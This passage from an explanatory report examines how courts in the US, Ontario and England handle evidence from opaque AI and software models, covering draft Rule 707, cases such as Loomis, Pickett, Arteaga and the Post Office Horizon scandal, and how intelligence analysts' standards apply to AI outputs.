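The committee began studying AI evidence in 2023, and Capra's argument became its draft Rule 707. The draft required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if a human giving the same evidence would have to. It exempted "simple scientific instruments." In June 2025 the committee's parent body voted to publish the draft for comment. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that the Justice Department cast the only vote against and that Furman did not know whether the rule should ultimately go ahead.

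The public was no more certain. Of 59 written comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. (The committee's minutes do not classify the other two.)

The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony, and parties should not be able to use them to avoid the safeguards that apply to human experts. The Justice Department replied that existing rules already cover AI evidence. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the department predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". Civil and criminal litigators warned that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

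Another group of critics shared the rule's aim but feared it would have the opposite effect. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Parties who previously could not be sure that a court would admit AI evidence without an expert might read a rule setting conditions for such evidence as permission to offer it.

A witness in the January 2026 hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that judges would have to translate language written for human experts into "the world of machines, models and algorithms". Capra wanted the same standard to apply whether or not an expert relies on the model. His position is stronger, since a party could otherwise choose the easier standard by deciding whether to call a witness. But because of the objection, the revised draft spells out Rule 702's requirements instead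 of just referring to them.

For the meeting on 7 May 2026, Capra prepared three redrafts, which differ in when a party needs an expert:

| Redraft | To persuade the judge to admit the output | In front of the jury |
|---|---|---|
| Version One | An expert is always necessary | No expert necessary |
| Version Two | An expert is ordinarily necessary, but other proof can suffice in exceptional circumstances | No expert necessary |
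| Version Three | An expert is always necessary | An expert must testify and face cross-examination |

All three replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required advance notice to the other side. They also exempted facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

Members preferred Version Two, which allows for the possibility that testing alone could one day establish that a system is reliable. Version Two may demand less than it appears to, since Roth noted that a party would have to "provide" an expert, which she took to allow a written statement instead of live testimony.

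Defining artificial intelligence remained a problem. The committee borrowed a definition from a 2020 statute, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set. On its face, this would include a points table that someone wrote by hand and put on a computer, even though anyone can read it. It would probably exclude the AirTag in Gafford, the case Capra used to show why judges need a stricter standard.

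The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the meeting that the department would rather have no Rule 707 and that the problem had not yet arisen. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing such evidence. The recent cases Capra collected give only modest support for a new rule. *Gafford* was about a tracking device, and the judge in *Gogic* kept the spreadsheets out. *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025) concerned a man whom St Louis police had arrested and jailed largely because of a mistaken face-recognition match. It was a civil claim over police training and had not reached trial, and a stricter rule for trials would not have prevented the arrest. But many rulings on evidence never appear in a published opinion, so a search of opinions could miss much of what defenders see.

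The committee decided not to advance the rule. The changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, and members wanted to hear from technical experts and practising lawyers first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect.

The experts came to Boston on 15 October 2026. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, describes the purpose of the event in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as deciding whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes were necessary, and if so how to write them. The opening panel was on deepfakes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy counsel told the committee she did not believe science would provide a way to detect AI images in future.

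The companion rule, draft Rule 901(c), would require someone who calls an item a deepfake to produce evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The rule doesn't help with opaque models, because a match score can be an authentic output of the program and still be wrong. The case for urgency is also weak. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge.

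By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. The obstacles were the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

### What the draft would do with an unexplained model

The draft note to Rule 707 directly addresses models that nobody can explain, so it is useful even if the committee shelves the rule. Judges consult such notes when they interpret a rule. Under this one, if "nobody is able to explain how the system has reached a result", the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still show reliability by having an expert show how developers trained the model and by proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies.

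The note misleadingly attributes inexplicability to a machine that has "developed the ability to program itself". An ordinary image classifier is just as hard to explain after its developers have frozen its weights. A judge who took the phrase literally might look only for self-modifying systems and admit the output of ordinary models without scrutiny.

Version Two also leaves unclear what would count as explaining a result. It ordinarily requires an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". An expert might describe the training procedure, which is the same for every output, or present a SHAP chart, which depends on the choice of reference cases. Someone who had studied the network's internals might offer a partial account of the calculation. A party could easily satisfy a lenient judge with the least informative of these explanations.

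The exception for validated models could become the usual route. Any developer can describe how it trained a model, and a company that sells software to police or litigants will normally have some test results, so much depends on how closely judges examine the tests. The note gives judges a fairly demanding list of things to consider: whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether people can reproduce or audit the output, whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and what the other side has learned about how and why the process works.

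A model's overall error rate can be a poor guide to its reliability in a particular case if the test conditions were different. Suppose a face-matching program makes 100 errors on 10,000 test pairs, an error rate of 1%. Of those pairs, 200 include a frame from a night-time security camera, and the program gets 40 of them wrong. Its error rate is 20% on night-time frames and 0.6% on everything else. If the prosecution's image comes from a night-time security camera, the 1% figure is accurate but far less relevant than the 20% figure.

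Jurs and DeVito think a court should refuse a model's output unless someone can trace the method that produced it, even if the model has passed a good set of tests. Rule 702 requires the method to be reliably applied to the case at hand, and a low error rate only describes many past cases. The horse classifier also showed that a model can score respectably with a worthless method. The note's own comparison with human experts supports their view. A witness who relies on experience has to explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, and the imaginary expert with only a track record could not do this.

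Feigenson and Carney argue the opposite, that independent testing can suffice. Daubert supports their position to the extent that it lists testing and error rates but has no separate factor for explanation. A strict tracing requirement would also exclude accurate evidence whichever party it helped, including a face comparison that pointed to someone other than the defendant, and it would encourage parties to supply plausible but unfaithful explanations.

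The committee's draft lies between these positions, though in practice closer to Feigenson and Carney, because it presumes against an unexplained model but lets test results rebut the presumption. That seems a sensible rule for a courtroom as long as the judge insists on independent tests under conditions like those in the case. Whether accuracy could ever be enough in principle is a larger question than admissibility. One merit of the stricter view is that courts demanding a traceable method would give developers of forensic software a strong reason to build an interpretable model where one performs equally well.

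*When Tech Disrupts Faster than Rules Adapt* (Rewald and Simon, 2025), another article excerpted by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, suggests an "explainable-enough" standard. Investigators would record the tools they used and make the method as reproducible as the technology allows, and the threshold would vary with the type of evidence. In Weber, a record of the prompt and the version of Copilot would have been a large improvement. But such a record lets the other side repeat a calculation without learning why it produced that result, so "auditable enough" might be a more accurate name.

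In 2026, law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposed treating AI statements as hearsay instead. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The federal rules define hearsay as statements by people, so a model's output currently falls outside the definition. Under Bellin's proposal, a party would need an exception to have the output admitted.

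According to Furman's report, the committee looked elsewhere because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reason is not very satisfying, since being unable to cross-examine the source of a statement is a good reason to be wary of it. A more practical difficulty with treating a model's output as hearsay is that many hearsay exceptions depend on the circumstances in which a person spoke, such as shock or a visit to the doctor, and these have no counterpart in a model. Judges would often have to fall back on the general exception for trustworthy statements, which would lead them to ask whether the model is reliable, as they would under Rule 707. Hearsay rules also suit a chatbot's prose better than a number from a matching program.

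The lack of cross-examination remains a problem after the judge has admitted the evidence. In *AI Evidence Rule Tweaks Encourage Judicial Guardrails* (2025), Siffert, a committee member, and his colleagues Berman and Kuang point out that an expert who satisfies the judge under Rule 702 then normally faces questions before the jury. Under Version Two, the jury might see only the output, or hear from a technician with no insight into it. The opponent could call an expert or show that the model had given inconsistent answers, much as the judge in Weber did by repeating a prompt. Under the draft note, judges should also consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such an instruction is easy to give, but it does not help jurors recognise when an output is wrong.

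### Ontario's draft rules

The rules Ontario is preparing for AI-generated evidence in civil cases begin with disclosure. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the province's Civil Rules Committee, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers, had submitted a heavily amended draft to the attorney general, with revised text due in November 2026.

If a party acknowledges that AI produced some or all of its evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. The committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that Ontario's human rights law prohibits. If the court finds that a party has concealed its use of AI, the evidence is presumptively inadmissible.

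The Ontario draft gives judges more discretion than Rule 707. Under Rule 707, a party would have to prove reliability in every case the rule covered, whereas an Ontario court "may" demand that proof. Rule 707 would also apply only when no expert testifies, while Ontario's rule depends on whether AI produced the material, so it avoids the gap between Rules 702 and 901 and would cover an expert's ChatGPT-written report as well as a printout. As Wilbur describes it, the draft does not separately require an explanation of an individual output, so a court could admit the output of an opaque model if there were good evidence of the model's validity.

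Canada's national guidance for judges is more conservative. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that the guidance creates no new law and relies on familiar tools such as authentication, reliability and cross-examination. It is mainly about fake recordings. In an Ontario case it cites, *R. v. Medow* (2025), the court accepted that deepfake technology was improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

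Ontario's drafters paid more attention than the Americans to the wording of prompts. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of their colleagues, or to compare their lack of productivity. The two prompts would produce materially different results. Prompts can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and legal privilege may protect them, so the draft gives the other side no automatic right to see them and leaves the decision to the judge. Lauwers says that a party may withhold its prompts, but then "we may not admit the evidence", because a slanted question could have made the answer unreliable.

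## What does the other side need in order to challenge a model's output?

To challenge a model's output, an opponent has to find a mistake in it and prove it to a judge. An explanation from the party that relies on the model may not help, since that party can choose a flattering one. Even an honest explanation can leave out what the opponent needs. A defendant who learns that a program matched his face mainly on the eyes and jaw still doesn't know how often it picks the wrong person, or whether a detective edited the photograph first.

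### What each kind of material can reveal

| Material | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Programming errors, undocumented steps | Whatever the model learned from its data |
| Training data | Missing groups, wrong labels, accidental clues like the copyright tag | Programming errors, and which clues the model really uses |
| Test results | Error rates, including rates for similar cases | A mistake in this case, or conditions nobody tested |
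| Logs of the case (inputs, settings, version, full output) | Wrong entries, edited photographs, results that someone left out | Flaws in the model itself |
| The right to run the system | Unstable outputs, the effect of changing one fact | Changes nobody thinks to try |

Lawyers often ask for source code, but its value depends on the system. If people wrote the method by hand, the code contains all of it. A neural network's code can be short and free of errors, but what the network learned is in its weights, and an expert can't run the network without them.

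Running the system can be more informative than examining its internals. Suppose a face search ranks a defendant first with a score of 0.83. His expert could remove his photographs from the database and repeat the search, without needing to understand the network. If a stranger now comes first with 0.82, the original score is weak evidence that the defendant is the man in the picture. If the best stranger scores 0.40, the original score is stronger evidence against him.

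### A secret score at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included risk scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the risk assessment, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record.

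Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because its owner, Northpointe, kept secret how it weighted the factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the inputs. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including one that recorded 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to dispute any of them.

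That only helps with one kind of mistake. If a clerk had typed 12 arrests instead of 2, Loomis could have pointed it out, but he had no way to learn how much the correction would lower his score, if at all. He also couldn't tell whether the formula gave arrests too much weight.

The court upheld the sentence but restricted future use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them, and must give reasons that support the sentence independently of the scores. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, such as that the weighting is secret and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

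These warnings are a poor substitute for a test. A judge who reads them knows to doubt a score of 8 out of 10, but not whether the right score is more likely to be 5 or 9. The court also relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and a defendant can't test that statement either.

The justices themselves had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and "few answers were available". The court had refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017.

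### Teachers who could not reproduce their scores

A federal court in Texas took a firmer position in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth in test results of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

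SAS refused to show its formulas and code to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher would and still could not reproduce the scores. The district had told teachers that it would not correct an error in one teacher's score, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to verify her own.

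The judge followed *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not retest their urine samples, which no longer existed. The controllers had received a description of the laboratory's methods and could cross-examine its director, but the appeals court held that this was not enough without a chance to run their own tests. The case is a good precedent for machine evidence because a general account of how a model works is much like a general account of how a laboratory works.

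The district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said that if an agency's policy of using secret scores denied people due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy.

The ruling allowed only the teachers' claim about fair procedure to go to trial. It rejected their other constitutional claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. On that point, the government may use "blunt tools". For the procedural claim, a score was accurate if SAS had correctly applied its own formula. Teachers could therefore win the right to check the calculation and still lose their jobs because of scores that measured teaching poorly.

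Education Week (2017) reported that the case ended in a settlement. According to the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores and to pay $237,000 in legal fees and expenses.

The two courts differed partly because the scores were used differently. The sentencing judge in Loomis said COMPAS confirmed other evidence, whereas Houston used EVAAS scores to define which teachers were ineffective. It makes sense to demand more access when more depends on the output, though an official can always describe a score as just one factor.

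### The source code of DNA software

*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) concerned a fatal shooting in Jersey City. Ordinary DNA analysis could not interpret swabs from the guns, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele handles small or mixed samples. It calculates

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did

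The program linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. At a hearing on whether the method was generally accepted, his lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining Mark Perlin, the company's co-founder. The trial judge refused, but New Jersey's Appellate Division reversed that decision.

The court held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" can get the code and development records of such software, under an order that protects the company. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's property and any other relevant facts. The published tests could not settle the matter, partly because Perlin or his employees had taken part in many of them. Upturn, an organisation that studies the fairness of technology, also pointed out that the version used on Pickett's samples was newer than any tested in the validation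 studies the prosecution cited.

The best argument for reading the code came from FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. Outside reviewers found that it dropped some DNA locations from the calculation without notifying the user. This step did not appear in the publications or validation material they examined. The court said the step made the program overestimate the likelihood of guilt.

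The court's other example, STRmix, is weaker. The court said that independent code review found false results in 60 cases, but it also accepted that testing had revealed the program's errors first. It noted in a footnote that the likelihood ratios in the original and corrected statements appeared to be the same. STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal of claims in the briefs, and prosecutors for the State of New Jersey later accused a defence expert of misrepresenting a newspaper article about the program. Both have an interest in defending STRmix. Even without this example, FST shows that validated software can contain an error that the tests miss.

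DeVito and Jurs counted one order like this, but there may be more, since the opinion mentions that courts had earlier ordered the disclosure of both FST's and STRmix's code.

### Face searches that never reach the jury

In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), prosecutors did not plan to present the model's output at trial. A man had robbed a shop of $8,950 and struck an employee with a pistol. A New Jersey intelligence centre found no match for a still from the security video. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, who took a new still, ran a search and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses each picked his photograph from a separate set of six.

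Arteaga's lawyers requested 13 items, including the software's name and version, its source code, its error rates, the original and edited photographs, the list of candidates and the analyst's notes. The prosecution supplied two and argued that its case rested on the witnesses.

The Appellate Division ordered it to produce the other 11. If the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses would have seen six photographs, none of them of the robber. He might have been one of the other candidates on the list. The court still let the prosecution use the identifications, so Arteaga would have to persuade a jury to doubt them.

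The list of 13 items fits hand-written software better than a neural network. It includes which facial points the system measures and how it weights them, but a network may not measure named points. The list omits the training data, although Arteaga's own expert called that data critical to judging the output.

The order apparently didn't help him much. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024) notes that the police had little other evidence and that he said he had never been to New Jersey.

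Other defendants began asking for the same 13 items. In the murder case against Tybear Miles, the trial judge ordered the prosecution to disclose all of them. The Appellate Division (2025) declined to intervene, reasoning that *Arteaga* applied because the prosecution did not dispute using face recognition.

On 24 June 2026 the state's Supreme Court rejected that approach in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026). Prosecutors must disclose which tools they used, including the version, performance figures, database and operator. They must also disclose how they used them, including the photograph they searched with, any edits and the results. These disclosures will be the minimum in most cases. To get source code and other proprietary information, a defendant has to show a particularised need, as in *Pickett*. Miles's lawyer had told the court he did not know whether the source code would help.

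The case shows how much basic records can matter. An informant had named a man in a video as "Fat Daddy", and police ran two searches with the man's Instagram picture. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten. The opinion first describes the other search as returning five images of Miles in the top five places, but later describes it as matching five other people. The first version would help the prosecution, while the second would help the defence. The state police had no record of any request, so even the source of the results was unclear.

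The ruling seems right to put the inexpensive, case-specific records first, since they are the most likely to reveal a botched search. Its weakness is that a company may call its training data proprietary too, and a defendant may need to see the data before he can show why he needs it. The ruling also does not expressly give the defence a right to run new searches.

### Trade secrets

Companies have a real interest in keeping their code secret. Perlin told the court in *Pickett* that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would value his code. Repeated disclosure increases the risk of a leak, and some companies might stop selling to police laboratories if they had to disclose their code.

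The usual answer is a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. Courts have long used such orders in disputes between companies, but whether the access is useful depends on the terms. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert view the code under supervision and on video, taking notes only by hand, with an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he could not run the code or email specialists in other fields. Perlin himself estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take eight and a half years, which is a good reason to let an expert search and run the code on a computer.

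A judge can instead appoint a neutral expert. Fewer people then see the secret, and one review can serve many cases. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered a breathalyser company to open its code to independent review, which found significant errors. But a neutral reviewer has less reason than the defence to keep looking for errors, and a defendant who can't see the code can't easily check the reviewer's work.

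Research licences would let scientists outside the company run its software on cases with known answers and publish the results. The scientists would not need the code, and they could run the tests before anyone was on trial. This is probably the best remedy for a neural network, whose code is of limited use, and it would also help defendants who can't afford an expert. Researchers would have to repeat the tests for each new version. Their results also could not reveal that a detective had edited a particular photograph.

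### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence* explains that once someone shows the software may have been faulty, the party relying on it must prove that it was working. Computer Weekly reports that the presumption replaced section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required proof that the computer was operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repealing section 69, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or due to bad data entry.

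From 1999, Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, reported false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office treated them as missing money and prosecuted people who ran the branches for theft and false accounting. Defendants had to produce evidence of a fault before the Post Office had to prove that Horizon worked, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the fault records.

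Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, asked for more disclosure about Horizon before her trial in 2010. Her lawyers asked the court to halt the case because she hadn't received it, but the court refused, and she went to prison while pregnant. Branch operators had to bring a civil case to get Fujitsu's log of known errors, and in 2019 the judge in that case found that bugs could cause false shortfalls. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, and held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose properly. Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

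Horizon was ordinary accounting software, so its faults were failures to do what its programmers intended. A machine-learning model, by contrast, can run exactly as built and still be wrong. A face-matching program can misidentify someone in a night-time image while working normally, so a defendant who looks for a malfunction will find none. A presumption that the computer worked properly should therefore carry no weight in deciding whether a match is correct. The Law Commission's reassurance also fails, because a false match looks just like a true one.

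In both situations, the law requires the defendant to provide proof that the other side holds. A prosecutor's duty to disclose is supposed to correct this imbalance, but it works badly when the prosecutor believes the system is reliable and doesn't look for faults.

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on reform in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The justice minister, Sarah Sackman, criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence when she announced the review. The ministry wants any reform to cover software-generated evidence, including AI, and exclude what a device merely records. It will have to define that distinction carefully, because someone could describe a Horizon balance as a record of transactions. The review closed on 15 April 2025. In September 2026 the ministry's web page still labelled it a "closed call for evidence",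 which suggests the government had not yet published a response.

### Substitutes for cross-examination

Andrea Roth, the law professor who spoke to the US rules committee about Rule 707, argued more broadly in *Machine Testimony* (2017) for safeguards against the particular ways machines can mislead. Cross-examination is supposed to expose a witness's lies, poor memory, mistaken perception or unclear language. A machine's output can mislead for comparable reasons, because a designer may have favoured one side, an operator may have entered the wrong data, or the method may not suit the case. Putting a machine under oath would achieve nothing, so Roth wants safeguards such as access to the system before trial, disclosure of its earlier outputs (much as prosecutors must disclose a witness's earlier statements), and the chance to question the people behind it.

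Some courts think the last of these is enough. The *Pickett* opinion mentions *People v. Wakefield* (2019), in which a New York appeals court treated Perlin as the real source of TrueAllele's statements and held that the defence's chance to cross-examine him protected the defendant's rights. Cross-examination is a reasonable way to test rules that Perlin wrote himself, although he may not know about bugs in his code. It works much less well for a neural network, because nobody wrote its weights.

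Repeating a prompt, as the judge did in *Matter of Weber*, can expose an unstable output that questioning the expert might have missed. But a biased network can return the same wrong match every time, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a match is correct. The defence also needs cases with known answers to test the model on.

Prosecutors mainly object that routine cases could become unmanageable if every breathalyser reading or phone record required disclosure of code and test data. *Miles* offers a workable answer by requiring basic records in most cases and more only when a defendant shows why he needs it. He still needs an expert to make that argument, and Arteaga's request succeeded with the help of a detailed expert declaration. A defendant whose lawyer can't afford an expert may get the records but be unable to use them.

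## What do intelligence analysts need before they can rely on a model?

Intelligence analysts write for ministers, commanders and officials who usually cannot see the underlying evidence and have little time to question it. They rarely face an opposing lawyer who looks for their mistakes. In *AI and Expertise*, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin describes intelligence as delegation. A minister cannot sit in on another government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so she relies on an intelligence service to do that and interpret what it finds. An analyst who passes on a model's output without being able to defend it has delegated the job again, but the minister can still question only the analyst.

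The evidence is also partial. A satellite passes over a site only at certain hours, an informant may be lying, and the other side is trying to hide what it is doing. Analysts often have to protect a source's identity, even from the person reading the report. They may also never learn whether a judgment was right. If a warning leads a government to tighten security and no attack follows, it can be impossible to tell whether the warning prevented an attack or was wrong. A lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid and can test its model against the results, but for many intelligence questions there are few known answers to test a model against.

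A bare score is therefore of little use to a decision-maker. Suppose a model gives a foreign diplomat a score of 0.9 for "hostile activity". An official who has to decide whether to expel the diplomat needs to know what he did and whether there could be an innocent reason for it. The analyst has to provide a judgment and defend it, whether or not anyone can explain how the model arrived at 0.9.

### The US and UK standards

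The US and Britain both tightened their rules after intelligence failures over Iraq's weapons. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces the US standards to a 2004 law that Congress passed after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, wrote the paper at Harvard's Belfer Center. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the British equivalent. The Butler Review of 2004 found that several key judgments about Iraq had not reflected the limits of the underlying intelligence. In response, the British government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets common standards.

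The US rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, four of which are especially hard to meet with an opaque model. Analysts should:

- describe the quality of their sources and methods;
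- explain how uncertain their judgments are, and why;
- separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments;
- assess plausible alternative explanations.

Accuracy is another of the nine, so an accurate report can still fail the rest.

Under the UK's shorter Common Analytical Standards, assessments should be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. PHIA (2025) defines an "auditable" report as one that is fully referenced so that its judgments have a solid evidence base.

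Analysts seem to believe in these rules. In *Policy for promoting analytic rigor in intelligence*, Mandel, Hendriks and Irwin (2022) surveyed 108 intelligence professionals, who strongly endorsed every part of the US directive that the survey covered. Their answers show what they consider good work, which may differ from what they manage under a deadline.

Both countries also assign fixed meanings to words for probability. The British terms below come from the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*.

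| US term | Probability | UK term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
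| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one.

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how sound the basis for a judgment is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She might also give a little-known general a 50% chance of seizing power, but with low confidence because she has almost no information about him. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers easily mistake one for the other.

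### Where an opaque output falls short

An analyst who doesn't know which reports a model's output depends on cannot describe its sources and may count the same evidence twice. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a group is planning an attack. An informant then sends a report that is three times as likely if the group is planning one as if it isn't. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If a model then raises an alert and she treats it as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. But if the model raised the alert because it had processed the informant's report, she has learned nothing new and the right figure is still 25%. She would have told the minister "roughly even chance" instead of "unlikely", and both pieces of evidence could have come from one unreliable informant.

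McMahon uses a surveillance report to show the difference between information and judgment. A suspected spy drives through stop lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and pulls over. If an AI tool summarises this as driving "evasively", it has turned three observations into a conclusion, and a lost or drunk driver might drive the same way. McMahon would require the tool to list the observations first, quote the original report and cite a source for the idea that such driving suggests counter-surveillance. If a later report showed that someone else had been driving, the tool should revise its findings.

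A classifier that returns only "evasive, 0.8" makes this separation much harder. Its output depends on both the drive and what the people who labelled its training examples considered evasive. Those assumptions are encoded in the weights, where the analyst can't easily find them.

A classifier can also leave out alternatives. If its only labels are "attack preparation" and "normal activity", it cannot suggest a military exercise. A language model can easily write several alternatives, but McMahon wants it to explain why each is less persuasive than the main judgment. Like any account a language model gives of itself, that explanation might not describe how the model reached its answer. This matters less here because an analyst can compare a suggested alternative with the evidence, wherever the idea came from. Some of the officials whom Hughes and colleagues interviewed wanted to use AI to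 challenge assessments in this way.

Analysts may misread a model's score. A classifier can return a middling score because a picture is blurred, or a high one for a vehicle unlike anything in its training data. Directive 203 requires analysts to give the causes of uncertainty, which they can't identify from a single number. A model's performance can also change after testing. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data became less like the training data. An adversary could cause this deliberately by repainting its vehicles.

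McMahon doesn't test any tool against his requirements, but he thinks tools may well be able to meet them. Most concern things an analyst can check in the output, such as citations and exact quotations, without understanding the model's internals. But he also endorses a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that explanations should correctly reflect how a system produced its output. Language models do not reliably meet that requirement, and a strict reading would exclude them from analysis. His list of checks is more practical, but it doesn't help much with an image classifier, which has no documents to cite.

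### Newer rules, and AI "coworkers"

McMahon proposed adding a paragraph on generative AI to Directive 203. It would require analysts who use such tools to rely on their independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* lists the directive's latest approval as June 2023, a year before McMahon wrote, so the paragraph has apparently not been added.

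A separate directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (Directive 505, 2025), now addresses some of the same issues. It makes staff responsible and accountable for analysis that uses AI, and they must be able to challenge or reject the AI's findings. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and, where relevant, design them so that analysts can follow Directive 203. Recipients must be told when AI produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless secrecy or operational reasons prevent it. The Federation of American Scientists still listed Directive 505 in July 2026.

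The directive's policy section requires agencies to keep data traceable between a system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", but it does not separately require an explanation for each output. Agencies could use the word "practicable" to excuse large gaps in traceability when the system is a large neural network. Traceability still seems the right priority, because it would let an analyst discover that an alert and an informant's report had the same origin. Agencies can also waive the minimum risk-management practices, and most of the directive does not apply to free public tools that they use unmodified and on ordinary terms.

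AI is already moving from sorting data to writing reports. In a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said AI coworkers would draft key judgments and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but "won't do the thinking for our analysts". That claim is hard to reconcile with having AI draft key judgments, which are the main product of an analyst's thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. Under Directive 505, staff would still be accountable for whatever analysis came from it.

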